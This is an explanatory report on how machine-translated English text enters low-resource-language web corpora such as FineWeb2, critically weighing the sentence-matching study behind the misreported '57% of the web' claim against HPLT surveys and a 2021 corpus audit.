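# Machine-translated English text passing as native writing in low-resource-language web corpora

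## How does English text come to pass as native writing in another language?

A large language model, the software behind chatbots, gets most of its command of a language in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. That text comes mainly from web corpora, which are large collections of text that software gathers from web pages, sorts by language and filters. English and about a dozen other languages each have a hundred million pages or more in such corpora. Most languages have far less, and in some of these much of the text appears to be machine-translated, at least some of it from English. The corpora usually label a page by its language but don't record whether it was translated, so a translated page counts the same as one written by a speaker of the language.

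A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, but the open web corpus FineWeb2 contains only 1.2 million Swahili documents, compared with 3.0 million in Icelandic, which fewer than half a million people speak (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025).

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software, whether or not a person later corrects it. Native-authored text is text originally written in the language it appears in. Human translation fits neither definition.

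Evidence that a page was machine translated does not always show that its content is foreign. A machine-translated Swahili page may have been written in French or Arabic rather than English. Even an English original does not guarantee an outsider perspective, meaning choices of subject, example, assumption or judgement that come from people outside the community that speaks the language. For example, a Kenyan journalist may write an article in English and use software to translate it into Swahili, with no outsider involved.

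### From an English page to a training file

Suppose someone in Ohio runs an advice site with a page on how to get colleagues to take you more seriously at work. It recommends speaking early in meetings and asking the manager for a yearly review. The owner pays for a service that translates the whole site into 40 languages, including Swahili. Each sentence on the page now appears on the web in 41 languages, counting English, so its multi-way parallelism is 41. Pairs of sentences that are translations of each other, such as an English sentence and its Swahili counterpart, are called bitext.

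A crawler, a program that visits web pages and stores copies, then finds the site. The most important crawler here belongs to Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that developers use to build most open web corpora. The crawler discovers new pages by following links, and multilingual sites often link each page to its translations. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* that Common Crawl may therefore pick up translations of pages it already holds more readily than other new pages.

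The next steps depend on who builds the corpus. FineWeb2 is a good example because its makers published every step. Penedo and colleagues took 96 Common Crawl snapshots, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024, and dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites. They then ran trafilatura, a program that extracts the text from a page's HTML code and is meant to keep the article and discard its surroundings. This removes the menu of 40 flags and, normally, any line in the banner or footer telling visitors that software translated the page. It also removes any HTML tags that list the page's versions in other languages for search engines, because they aren't text. After extraction, the web address is almost all that remains of the text's provenance, the record of where it came from, who wrote it and whether it was translated.

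A classifier had already picked out documents for FineWeb, an earlier English-only corpus. It selected those it scored as English with a confidence of at least 0.65, about 40% of the total, including the original Ohio page. FineWeb2 starts from the remaining 60%, which includes the Swahili copy.

Next, language identification software labels each text with its language, but the label carries no information about the writer. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID, which distinguishes about 1,880 languages from short runs of characters and gives each label a confidence score. The team set the minimum score for each language at the median score for that language minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For Swahili the minimum was 0.3, which removed about 64% of the documents GlotLID had labelled Swahili. This seems to have helped, since a small test model trained on the remaining documents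 scored 10.9% on the team's combined benchmarks, against 8.8% for one trained without the cut. But the cut filters out noise and wrong labels, not competent translations, which have little in them to lower the score because they consist of Swahili words in Swahili sentences.

Deduplication then removes near-copies. It compares documents within each language by their five-word sequences and keeps one from each cluster of similar documents. A Swahili translation shares almost no five-word sequences with its English source, and the two are in different corpora, so deduplication keeps the translation as if it were an original document.

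The quality filters check form. A document must have between 50 and 100,000 words and contain at least two of the language's most common words. Other rules limit repeated lines, bullet points and lines that end without punctuation. An advice article in full sentences should pass all of them, whether it is translated or in the original English. The last step, which the team calls rehydration, gives extra weight to documents from cluster sizes that did well under the filters, and these can count up to ten times in training. If several snapshots include the Ohio page, its Swahili version may get more weight than an article that a Swahili newspaper posted once.

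None of the steps that Penedo and colleagues describe tests whether a text is a translation. Such a test is conceivable because translated text tends to have measurable traits, known as translationese, that distinguish it from text first written in the language. How well software can detect these traits is a separate problem.

The pipeline has defences against untranslated English. It initially labelled two terabytes of text as Dagbani, an implausible amount for a Ghanaian language with around a million speakers. Most of the text was mislabelled English and German, and a corrected list of common Dagbani words removed more than 99% of it. For roughly a third of the languages, where contamination looked high, the team added a filter that drops documents containing no words distinctive of the language. Native speakers of Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, checked a sample of the documents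 labelled as Gilaki. Only 2% were really in Gilaki before this filter, and 27% after it. The filter kept 95% of the genuine Gilaki documents.

All of this effort goes into identifying a page's language, and a translated page is in the target language. Where the distinctive-word filter proved too strict, the team kept documents whose web address contained the language's name or code. This favours translated pages, because translation services routinely put language codes in the addresses of the pages they generate.

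Usually no one is trying to pass off translated English text as native writing. A site owner in Ohio may have announced the translation at the top of every page, but processing removed the announcement. The training file then contained only a block of text labeled "Swahili", next to blocks that Swahili speakers wrote.

### Who publishes the translations

Some English text is machine-translated to earn advertising revenue. A site that earns money per visitor can attract more visitors by publishing in more languages, and machine translation makes each added language almost free. Thompson and colleagues consider this the likely reason low-quality English articles appear in so many languages, though they inferred the motive from the articles and did not ask the site owners.

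The motive is easier to document at Reddit, a discussion site that sells advertising. According to Search Engine Land's *Reddit uses AI to translate millions of pages*, Google accepts the translations as long as users find them valuable. PPC Land reports that Reddit's machine translation supports 35 languages and that the company sees it as a way to attract users abroad. Thirty-five languages is too few to include most low-resource ones, so Reddit is better evidence of the motive than of any effect on those languages.

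Google used to advise site owners to keep search engines away from automatically translated pages by using robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Softens Its Stance On Automated Translation Using AI* reports that Google deleted that advice without replacing it. The deletion may matter less than it sounds, since Google said in a note quoted by Search Engine Journal that it had changed only the documentation and not the behaviour of its search engine. Still, a site owner who followed the old advice with a rule for all crawlers would also have asked corpus builders' crawlers to stay away.

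Translation plug-ins, which a site owner can install in a few minutes, make publishing translated pages nearly automatic. GTranslate, a plug-in for the website software WordPress, offers 103 languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Chichewa and Samoan. The free version translates in the visitor's browser, keeps the same web address and stores nothing, so a crawler that saves the page should get only the original. It also hides the Google Translate bar at the top of the page, so visitors have one fewer sign that the text is translated. The paid version hosts a translated mirror of the site, with a separate address for every language, and opens it to search engines. Owners can correct the translations but don't have to. The maker lists "Increase traffic and AdSense revenue" among the paid features; AdSense is Google's programme for paying sites that show advertisements. Advertising-funded sites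 thus often use plug-ins to multiply their pages, though a hotel or a church may use the same one.

Some evidence suggests that translation plug-ins account for a lot of this text. The makers of ParaCrawl, a project that collects bitext from the web, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules against common plug-ins remove most of the bitext scraped in low-resource languages that popular MT systems support. This was a private communication without figures, and it concerns only bitext, but it comes from people who handle the raw data.

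Other publishers aren't trying to make money. A charity, for example, may machine-translate its health leaflets because it couldn't otherwise offer them in that language. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes well-intentioned people who publish machine-translated material to narrow the gap between languages, and many of them don't know enough to check it. The text stays online uncorrected and becomes training data. On Wikipedia, this has had serious consequences in some small languages, but the site also has a more careful process. Its Content Translation tool produces a machine-translated draft, and a volunteer editor decides what to keep, according to Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog. The edited article still counts as machine translation in the sense used here.

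### Why small languages are more exposed

The Ohio site produces about the same number of pages in each of its 40 languages, but the amount of native writing in those languages differs by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Most of the harm comes from this difference, because the site's pages make up a much larger share of the text in languages with little native writing.

If a language has *n* native-authored pages and translators add *t* pages, the translated share is *t* / (*t* + *n*). The same number of translated pages therefore makes up a larger share of a smaller language's text, even if nobody singles that language out. In a language with 10 million native pages, 100,000 translated pages make up 1% of the total and would have little effect on a model trained on all of it. The share rises to 9% with one million native pages, 50% with 100,000, and 91% with 10,000.

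Real corpora have gaps of this size. Penedo and colleagues list 699 million Russian documents in FineWeb2, about 580 times the Swahili figure. If 100,000 documents in each language were translations, they would make up about one in 7,000 Russian documents and one in 12 Swahili documents. Most languages in the corpus have far less text than Swahili. Only 203 of its 1,868 combinations of language and script have 10,000 documents or more. In most of the others, one medium-sized translated website could supply more documents than all other sources combined.

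For the very smallest languages, though, in 70% of those 1,868 combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible-related or Wikipedia-related sites, mostly Bible sites. Scripture in these languages is generally translated by humans. It is a narrow basis for learning a language and is not native writing, but it did not come from mass machine translation.

### Which languages translation software can reach

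A site owner can mass-produce machine-translated text only in languages that some translation system supports, so Thompson and colleagues do not expect the pattern they found in 90 common web languages to extend to languages without machine translation.

Free machine translation has been online since 1997, and its language coverage has grown quickly. In May 2022 Google Translate reached 133 languages, with some 7,000 still unsupported, according to India Today NE's *Google translate includes 24 new language breaking language barriers*. In 2024 Google added 110 more at once, about a quarter of them from Africa, including Fon, Luo, Venda and Wolof. By April 2026 the service handled almost 250 languages, covering 95% of the world's population, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). People translate about a trillion words a month with Google Translate and Google's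 related tools.

The other large services cover fewer languages. Microsoft's *Azure Translator Text translation* reports 135. DeepL, a German company that long offered only a few dozen, passed 100 in January 2026 when it added Welsh, according to Price (2026) in *Welsh language launched on leading global AI platform*. MinT, the Wikimedia Foundation's translation service, runs on openly available models and covers more than 200 languages, over 70 of which had no machine translation before, according to Diff.

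Thousands of languages therefore still escape this kind of flooding because the major services cannot translate into them. The exposed languages are those with a translation system but little else online, and each expansion adds to their number. These changes show up late in corpora. FineWeb2's snapshots begin three years before Google moved to neural networks in 2016, so they can include the clumsier output of older systems, which stays online until someone removes it. The snapshots end in April 2024, before Google added 110 languages that June, so whatever Google Translate has since contributed to the web in Fon or Venda will appear only in later corpora.

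## What did the largest study of translated web text measure?

Mehak Dhaliwal, Brian Thompson and three others used 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages to try to find out how widespread machine-translated text is on the web. Dhaliwal, then an intern at Amazon, said in Vice's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine* that the study followed an observation by several colleagues who worked on machine translation and were native speakers of low-resource languages. They had noticed that much of the web in their own languages looked machine-translated.

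Thompson and colleagues counted how many languages each sentence appears in on the web, and argued that sentences found in many languages are mostly machine-translated. They did not test directly whether any given sentence came from translation software, so their count is much more secure than their argument about where the translations came from. Other researchers had detected machine translation from features of the text itself, but the team knew of nobody who had used this count.

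### How ccMatrix pairs sentences

The study used ccMatrix, a public collection of bitext that a team at Facebook AI had built to train translation systems (Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues, 2021, *CCMatrix*). The team started with 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They split the pages into sentences, removed duplicates and ran two language identification programs on every sentence, discarding those with conflicting or low-confidence results. This left 71 billion unique sentences, 14.3 billion of them in English.

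Most earlier methods of collecting bitext on this scale first matched whole documents, such as the English and French versions of a page, and then paired the sentences inside them. ccMatrix instead compares all the sentences in one language with all the sentences in another, whatever page or website they come from. This finds far more pairs, but it can also pair two sentences that happen to mean similar things when neither is a translation of the other.

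The comparison relies on LASER, a program that converts a sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar embeddings in any of the roughly 90 languages LASER covers. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

A fixed cut-off on cosine similarity works badly because some sentences have many near neighbours. "Thank you very much" is close to hundreds of other polite phrases, whereas a sentence about the wiring of a particular boat is close to almost nothing except its own translation. Schwenk's team therefore used a ratio, the margin:

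M(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [½A(x) + ½A(y)]

Here x and y are sentences in two languages, A(x) is the average cosine similarity between x and its 16 nearest neighbours in the other language, and A(y) is the same average for y. Suppose the boat sentence and its Swahili counterpart have a similarity of 0.90, and their neighbourhood averages are 0.80 and 0.84. The mean of those averages is 0.82, so the margin is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10. Two polite phrases might have a higher similarity, 0.95, but if their averages are both 0.93, their margin is only 1.02.

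ccMatrix keeps pairs with a margin of at least 1.06. Schwenk and colleagues chose that value because translation systems trained on the resulting pairs did well in trials, for example between Hungarian and Danish. It is a sensible cut-off for training data, where some bad pairs do little damage. It doesn't guarantee that a particular pair is a translation.

Ninety languages form 4,005 language pairs, and searching all of them would have taken too much computation. The team sorted the languages into twelve groups, mostly by family, and picked 27 major languages as bridges. They searched every pair of bridge languages plus some other pairs, 1,197 in total. The search produced 10.8 billion sentence pairs, of which only 2.9 billion include English.

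### From pairs to groups

Pair counts exaggerate how much translated text there is. One sentence that exists in 11 languages can produce 55 pairs. Schwenk and colleagues list 9 million Swahili sentences but 61.3 million pairs that include one, almost seven pairs for every sentence. English has about one pair for every five sentences. The share of Swahili sentences that have a counterpart can't be calculated from these figures, because a few sentences may account for a large number of pairs. A sentence can also match several sentences in one other language. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, has about a million sentences in the data and 1.7 million pairs with English.

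Thompson and colleagues therefore merged the pairs into groups, each meant to hold one sentence in all the languages where it appears. The procedure goes through the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest. Amazon Science's *MWccMatrix*, the page that accompanies the released code, gives some real groups from the result. One has an English sentence advising travellers not to take taxis because they charge a lot, with counterparts in Spanish, Chinese and Farsi. With invented margins, that group could have formed like this:

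- English and Spanish, 1.21. Neither sentence has a group yet, so they start one.
- English and Chinese, 1.17. The English sentence already has a group, and the Chinese sentence joins it.
- Spanish and Chinese, 1.15. Both are already in the group, so nothing changes.
- Spanish and a second English version that differs by one comma, 1.12. The second English version joins for now.
- English and Farsi, 1.07. The Farsi sentence joins.

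A clean-up step then removes the second English version, because each group may keep only one sentence per language. The finished group has four languages, so each of its sentences has a multi-way parallelism of 4.

The Farsi sentence in the real group is not quite a translation of the English one. It advises people to use public transport because taxis charge a lot. A new sentence needs to match only one already in the group, so the meaning can drift as the group grows. The procedure can also fail to join translations that belong together. If two groups have formed separately and a later pair connects them, they stay separate, so a text that exists in ten languages may count as two texts in five languages each.

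The study counted 10.9 billion sentence pairs in ccMatrix, or 21.7 billion sentences with repeats. Merging reduced these to 7.9 billion unique sentences in 2.19 billion groups, and removing near-duplicates left 6.4 billion sentences. The merged corpus includes only sentences with at least one counterpart in another language.

### What changes as the groups grow

About 62.5% of the groups have just two languages, and the other 37.5% have three or more. Larger groups hold more sentences each, so 57.1% of the sentences in the corpus, or 3.63 billion, exist in at least three languages. The table combines Thompson and colleagues' results for groups of different sizes.

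| Languages in the group | Groups (millions) | Share of the corpus's sentences | Estimated translation quality | Share about conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Parallelism also depends on the language. It averages 4.0 for sentences in the ten languages with the most text in ccMatrix and 8.6 for those in the ten with the least. Some of this difference comes from the amount of text in each language. Dhaliwal told Vice that a sentence is more likely to have a counterpart in French than in a low-resource language because there is much more French text. A publisher who translates a text into Xhosa has usually already translated it into French and Spanish.

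The quality scores come from CometQE, a model that estimates how good a translation is by comparing it with the original sentence, without a human translation for reference. The team scored a million random pairs for each language combination at each group size. Scores fell steadily as the groups grew in all eight translation directions tested. The drop from the smallest groups to the largest was 8.8 points for Chinese into English and 3.3 points for Japanese into English.

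Professional linguists sorted 10,000 random English sentences into 20 topics. The share of conversation and opinion almost doubled from the smallest group to the largest. Business fell from 10.6% to 6.6%, news from 12.2% to 9.5%, and law and government from 7.2% to 4.8%. Religion was one of the few topics to gain, rising from 3.4% to 5.4%.

Conversation and opinion is a very broad category. Its examples in the linguists' instructions include a line from a story about a warrior who trusted his own abilities and an angry forum post asking someone to go away. The rise to 40.1% shows a shift away from specialised subjects, but it doesn't show that 40.1% of these sentences come from low-quality advice articles. Sentences in large groups are also shorter and more predictable, but that could be true of ordinary dialogue as well as low-quality articles.

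### Are sentences in many languages mostly machine-translated?

Thompson and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of web text in lower-resource languages is machine-translated. They reason that sentences found in many languages are mostly machine-translated, that most translations in lower-resource languages are sentences of this type, and that a large share of all sentences in those languages have a translation in at least one other language.

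The main evidence that large groups are MT is the drop in quality, which was measured only in language pairs drawn from English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. These are among the best-resourced languages on the web. "A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated" explains that CometQE learned from human ratings of translations in such pairs and should be most accurate there. That is a good reason for the choice, but the study therefore scored no translations into low-resource languages. Vice reported that lower-resource languages tended to have much worse translations. This may well be true, since translation systems have less text to learn from in those languages, but the study didn't measure it.

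If something other than MT lowered the scores in larger groups, it probably wasn't sentence length. In translations that human experts had marked for errors, Amazon Science found that longer sentences had worse scores, so the short sentences in large groups should have scored better than average. Indirect translation can't account for much of the drop either. If a page began in English, its French and German versions are separate translations of the English and may match each other poorly even if both are good. But the French–German scores fell by about 6 points, slightly less than the English–German ones.

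Loose matching is a more serious problem. One group among Amazon Science's examples matches the English sentence "My goal became to simply sit" with sentences in six other languages. The German one means roughly "all I want now is to sit down", the Russian one means "our task is at least to sit down", and the Japanese one is addressed to a teacher and suggests sitting down. These are almost certainly seven unrelated sentences by seven people, so it is possible that none of them is a translation. Another group of seven appears to consist of labels from online shops, with discounts from 20% to 32%, and the Polish label has "blood and beauty" where the others have health.

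Loose matching could produce the same pattern as mass translation. Short, everyday sentences are the most likely to be matched by chance with sentences in many languages. These matches would form large groups, often count as conversation, and score poorly as translations of each other. The margin should filter out many of them, since it penalises sentences with lots of near neighbours, but it clearly misses some. Amazon Science shows only seven groups and doesn't say how it picked them, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. A sample of a few hundred large groups, read by people who know the languages, would have done much to settle the question.

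Other examples on the same page support the paper's conclusion. In a group of six languages, the English sentence mentions the two most dangerous drugs but has a dash in place of one name, followed by "and tobacco". The German, Norwegian, Chinese and Korean versions have the same gap. A human translator would probably have noticed it and written "alcohol", as the Dutch version does. In a group of only two languages, a character in the English text recalls the year "our Order was founded", and the Chinese version uses the word for a purchase order. MT therefore occurs in the smallest groups too, and the quality scores are evidence that it is more common in large groups, not that group size cleanly separates human from machine translation.

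LASER also biases the results. Using data from WMT, a yearly translation competition, Amazon Science found that LASER gives MT higher scores than human translation. This is unsurprising, because software tends to follow the original more closely than human translators, who rephrase. Human translations are therefore more likely to fall below the 1.06 cut-off and drop out of ccMatrix, which makes MT look like a larger share of all translation than it is. The bias matters less for the claim about total text, since leaving out human translations can't add any MT to the count. The study cites its LASER experiments, alongside the quality scores, as evidence that large groups are MT.

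### From translations to the whole web of a small language

High parallelism in a small language can have causes other than machine translation. Much of the text in the smallest languages consists of Bible translations made by people, and each verse has counterparts in nearly every larger language. Vice names Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, as an example of the languages with an average parallelism of 8.6. Google Translate added Wolof in 2024, four years after the last page in ccMatrix, so most of the Wolof sentences in the corpus probably have another explanation, such as human translation, wrong language labels or chance matches.

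Xhosa, which Vice also names, is different because Google Translate already supported it when Common Crawl collected these pages. An average over ten languages can hide the difference between languages that translation software supported and those it didn't.

To calculate what share of each language's web sentences had a counterpart in another language, Thompson and colleagues also needed the total amount of text in each language. They used totals from Schwenk and colleagues, which covered only 54 of the 90 languages. The paper's text gives figures for two of these, reporting that 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences have at least one counterpart. The rest appear in a bar chart, and the paper describes the fraction in lower-resource languages as large. The released code doesn't list the shares, so precise percentages for other languages that circulate online are somewhat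 suspect.

The 54 languages include several small ones, such as Swahili (9 million sentences in the data), Nepali (19 million) and Sinhala (32 million). But the total number of sentences is unknown for the other 36 languages, which have the least text and include the ten with the average parallelism of 8.6. The study therefore measured the translated share of text only in larger languages with lower parallelism, not in the languages that gave the most striking evidence of mass translation. Counting the missing sentences would have meant processing the Common Crawl snapshots again, which the researchers considered too expensive.

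Even in the 54 languages, the study measured the share of sentences that have a counterpart in another language, not the share that are translations. Either sentence in a pair may be the original, and a note in the paper says the study does not try to determine which way a sentence was translated. The difference is large for English. If most mass translation starts from English, many of the 9.4% of English sentences with counterparts are originals rather than translations.

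The direction of translation is easier to guess for small languages. In a group of nine sentences that really do translate one another, at most one can be the original, and publishers seldom start in a small language and translate into eight others. A Swahili sentence in a large group is therefore very likely a translation, provided the group isn't made up of chance matches. But a Swahili sentence with a single English counterpart could easily be a Kenyan newspaper's own writing, which it also published in English.

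ccMatrix may also be unrepresentative of the web. Thompson and colleagues preferred it to ParaCrawl because ParaCrawl seeks out sites with a lot of bitext, which would have raised the share of translations. But if Common Crawl, the source of ccMatrix, has a surplus of translated pages, the study is still a poor guide to the web as a whole. It could still be a good guide to training data, which comes mostly from Common Crawl.

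The conclusion is probably right for languages such as Swahili, which have little text and were already covered by the main translation services by 2020. Speakers of low-resource languages had noticed the same thing before anyone measured it, the average Swahili sentence appears in almost seven pairs, and a site owner could easily have produced this pattern with a translation plug-in. But the evidence supports nothing more precise than "a large fraction", because the study doesn't estimate what percentage of the text in Swahili or any other language is MT.

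The age of the data adds to the uncertainty. The most recent pages are from February 2020, and much of the MT in them probably came from older, clumsier systems. Since 2020, Google Translate has more than doubled its number of languages, and its output has become harder to tell from human writing. Both changes could have raised the share of MT in small languages. But speakers of these languages have also kept writing, and the study has no later snapshot for comparison.

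### Did the text begin in English?

The evidence that the text originated in English is much weaker than the evidence that it was machine-translated. Thompson and colleagues took a random sample of 100 English sentences from highly parallel groups, all in the conversation and opinion category. The sentences were mostly five to ten words long and hard to judge alone, so the team searched the web for them. The vast majority came from articles that the team considered low-quality and that needed little or no expertise to write, such as one with six tips for new boat owners. The team found no translationese or other errors suggesting that the articles had been translated into English, and inferred that the text was written in English and then translated into other languages.

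This is reasonable evidence about those 100 sentences. Fluent readers can usually spot bad translations into English, particularly in a whole article, and MT from 2020 and earlier left plenty of traces. But the sample contained only English sentences on one of 20 topics, and 60% of the English sentences in the largest groups are on other topics. The team doesn't report tracing the Swahili or Nepali counterparts of any sentence back to a page, which would have shown whether the translated article existed and where it came from. They acknowledge that more work is needed to know whether the finding holds for other topics, languages and levels of parallelism.

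Text is also translated into English. One of Amazon Science's examples pairs a fluent Chinese sentence about a university computing course with a barely grammatical English version that refers to "this major's knowledge". The English is obviously the translation. This group has only two languages, so it doesn't contradict a finding about large groups, but it shows why English text in a match doesn't prove that the source was English.

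Only 2.9 billion of the 10.8 billion pairs (27%) include English, but English could still be the source of most of the text. If someone translates an English page into ten languages, each sentence can form 55 pairs, of which only ten include English and the other 45 match one translation with another. The 27% share is equally compatible with a mixture of sources.

English is still the best guess for the source language of the advice articles, but the study does not establish the source language of the other translated text in small languages. It provides even less evidence about whether the content reflects an outsider perspective, because the linguists classified sentences by topic, not by author or intended audience.

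### Why "57% of the web" is wrong

The study's best-known number is also the most often misreported. According to Vice, the researchers found that "over half of the sentences on the web" had been translated into two or more languages. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* then reported that 57% of online content is either AI-generated or translated with AI. Windows Central's headline went further and put the share of AI-generated content at 57%. Several readers objected in the discussion of *Sam Altman indicated it's impossible to create ChatGPT without copyrighted material*, pointing out that the study concerns machine translation, which is much older than chatbots.

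The readers were right, since the last page in ccMatrix predates the release of ChatGPT by more than two and a half years. But the headline would still be wrong if it said "machine-translated" instead of "AI-generated". The 57.1% is a share of the merged corpus, not of all sentences on the web, and the corpus includes a sentence only if it has a counterpart in another language. Among sentences with at least one counterpart, 57.1% exist in three or more languages.

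Before near-duplicates were removed, the merged corpus had 7.9 billion unique sentences, and the crawl it came from had 71 billion. So roughly 11% of the crawl's sentences had a counterpart in another language, and about 5% belonged to groups of three or more languages. The share that was machine-translated could be lower than 11%, because some of the matched sentences are originals, human translations or chance matches. It could also be higher, because LASER misses some translations and the originals of others may not be in the crawl.

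Even a correct figure for the whole web would reveal little about low-resource languages. English alone accounts for a fifth of the 71 billion sentences, and the large languages together account for nearly all of them. If all of the roughly one million Malagasy sentences in the crawl were machine-translated, they would add only about a thousandth of a percentage point to the overall MT share.

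## How much machine-translated text have other surveys found?

Other surveys of web text have reported less machine translation than Thompson and colleagues' sentence matching suggests, but most were designed to check whether text was readable and in the right language, not to count machine translations. A competent machine translation passes both checks.

### An automatic label in HPLT 2.0

HPLT is a European research project that builds open web corpora. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes its second release, HPLT 2.0, which covers 193 languages. The pages date from 2012 to 2023 and come from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old websites.

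A classifier sorted the documents by type, such as narrative, opinion or song lyrics. One of its nine main types is "machine translated", and 3.3% of the English documents got that label. Another 23.6% got more than one label, and some of these may also be machine translations. The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes.

This figure matters least for English. The 3.3% is an estimate of text translated into English, so it doesn't conflict with Thompson and colleagues' 9.4%, which also includes text originally written in English.

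Burchell and colleagues break the labels down only for English. They published labels for other languages too, with a certainty score for each document, so anyone with enough storage could count the documents labelled machine-translated in Nepali or Somali. For the next release, *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier labelled 84% of Nepali documents and 77% of Somali ones as narrative, a type that includes news reports. If each document counts once, at most 16% of the Nepali documents and 23% of the Somali ones can have the machine-translated label. The actual share of machine-translated text could be higher, because the classifier may label a well-translated news report as narrative.

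Before the classifier ran, HPLT 2.0 had also removed pages whose HTML contained tags or attributes that indicate machine translation. The 3.3% therefore leaves out the translations that were easiest to recognise.

### What readers marked as unnatural

People also read samples from both releases. For HPLT 2.0, they read 200 documents in each of 22 languages (600 in Russian) and marked those that looked mostly unnatural. The instructions gave search-keyword lists and leftover website text as examples of unnatural text, but not machine translation. Readers marked none of the Bengali documents, 3% of the Scottish Gaelic ones and 28% of those in Asturian, a small language of northern Spain. They complained mainly about product lists, stray menus and advertisements with uneven grammar. Some of the advertisements could well be MT, but the survey has no separate count of them.

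For HPLT 3.0, the team added "very obvious machine translation" to the definition of unnatural text. Native or fluent speakers read between 50 and 1,000 documents in each of 23 languages. Oepen and colleagues report ranges that account for sample size. Unnatural text made up 0–5% of the documents in Yoruba, 1–6% in Hindi, 13–23% in Japanese and 24–30% in Czech.

These figures seem a poor guide to MT, since they would implausibly give Czech, with 107 million documents in the corpus, a much higher share of it than Yoruba. One Czech reader marked 34% of texts as unnatural and another marked 1%, which Oepen and colleagues attribute to a vague definition and personal judgement. The range of 24–30% doesn't reflect this disagreement, because it allows only for chance in which documents the readers were given. A larger sample would have narrowed the range without reducing the disagreement.

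The results also differ between the two releases. The share of unnatural text fell from 28% to 2–8% in Asturian and from 25% to 2–8% in Chinese, but rose from 9% to 24–30% in Czech. HPLT 3.0 contains more Common Crawl text and removes duplicates more thoroughly, which may explain some of the decreases. The increase in Czech probably has more to do with differences between the people who judged the text.

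These percentages can't be used to rank languages by how much machine-translated text their corpora contain. But the Yoruba result does suggest that blatant machine translation is uncommon in the filtered Yoruba documents.

### Why the estimates differ so much

A recent audit of Slovak web text shows how easily readers can miss fluent machine translation. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave an AI agent access to the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 and asked it to find systematic defects. The agent could run statistics on the whole corpus but could read no more than 300 documents in each of three runs. For every defect it suspected, it wrote a rule to select the affected documents. A native speaker then judged a sample of the documents each rule selected, mixed with random documents, without seeing their web addresses.

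In one run the agent reported a network of machine-translated sites whose addresses begin with "slo.". The network has 73,835 documents, or 0.28% of the corpus. The native speaker checked 14 of them and found one defective, about the same rate as in the random documents. But the speaker judged whether each text was in Slovak and useful, not whether it was a translation, so good machine translation would have passed. The result neither confirms nor refutes the agent's suspicion, and Šuppa and colleagues kept the rule in their released tests as an unconfirmed candidate.

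The measured share also depends on the unit counted. The largest defect in the Slovak corpus, a farm of machine-generated pages hosted on free subdomains, accounts for 5.3% of the documents but 12.3% of the words, because its pages are more than twice as long as the average. HPLT reports shares of documents, while Thompson and colleagues report shares of unique sentences, so their figures could differ by a factor of two or more even if both teams had examined the same pages without error.

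Šuppa and colleagues don't establish whether the farm's text is translated or generated from scratch. The text was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one 2023 crawl. The sentence-matching data ended in February 2020, too early to include a change like this.

The figures also differ because the corpora were filtered differently. CCMatrix kept almost any sentence with a clear language label. HPLT 2.0 removed pages with MT tags, documents that were shorter than 500 characters or made up of very short lines, and anything with a low quality score. Most translated shop labels, which turned up in at least one of the matched groups, would fail these tests, so HPLT's readers started with a cleaner collection.

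Sentence matching probably overestimates the share of machine-translated text, because not every matched sentence was translated by software. Counts of obviously bad text probably underestimate it. The true share in most languages probably lies between the two estimates, which are far apart.

### The 2021 audit of 205 corpora

Much of the concern about web data in small languages goes back to an audit by 51 volunteers. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 205 corpora, each one language's part of one of five public datasets. The pages are from 2020 or earlier.

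The volunteers labelled about 100 random lines from each corpus as correct, in the wrong language, or not language. In bitext, they could also label a line as a wrong translation. None of the sampled lines were correct in 15 corpora, and fewer than half were correct in 87.

The audit looked for junk text and didn't try to detect machine translation. A fluent machine-translated sentence in the right language counted as correct, and the team asked volunteers to be forgiving of translation mistakes. Many volunteers didn't speak the language they were checking and relied on dictionaries and web searches. Those can help a non-speaker spot the wrong language, such as the Kinyarwanda that made up much of the "Shona" in one dataset, but they would hardly help one notice that a Shona sentence sounds translated. Kreutzer and colleagues named the share of machine-translated text as an important gap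 in their analysis and recommended that future audits add a class for text that is in the right language but unnatural.

The audit did show how bad data in small languages can go unnoticed. In mC4, the training data for the multilingual model mT5, 93% of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when every language counted equally. A corpus-wide average would hide MT in small languages in the same way.

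It also gives a reason to distrust sentence matching in small languages. One of the five datasets, WikiMatrix, contains sentence pairs that Schwenk and others found in Wikipedia with LASER and a margin, the method they later used for ccMatrix. In the 20 WikiMatrix corpora that the volunteers checked, an average of 68% of the pairs were not translations of each other. One pair matched an English sentence about Boris Johnson as British prime minister with a Dutch one about Mark Rutte as Dutch prime minister. Such near-misses are common in Wikipedia because its articles cover the same subjects in similar words, so the error rate in ccMatrix may well be lower. But even half that rate would seriously weaken the claim that small languages are full of translations.

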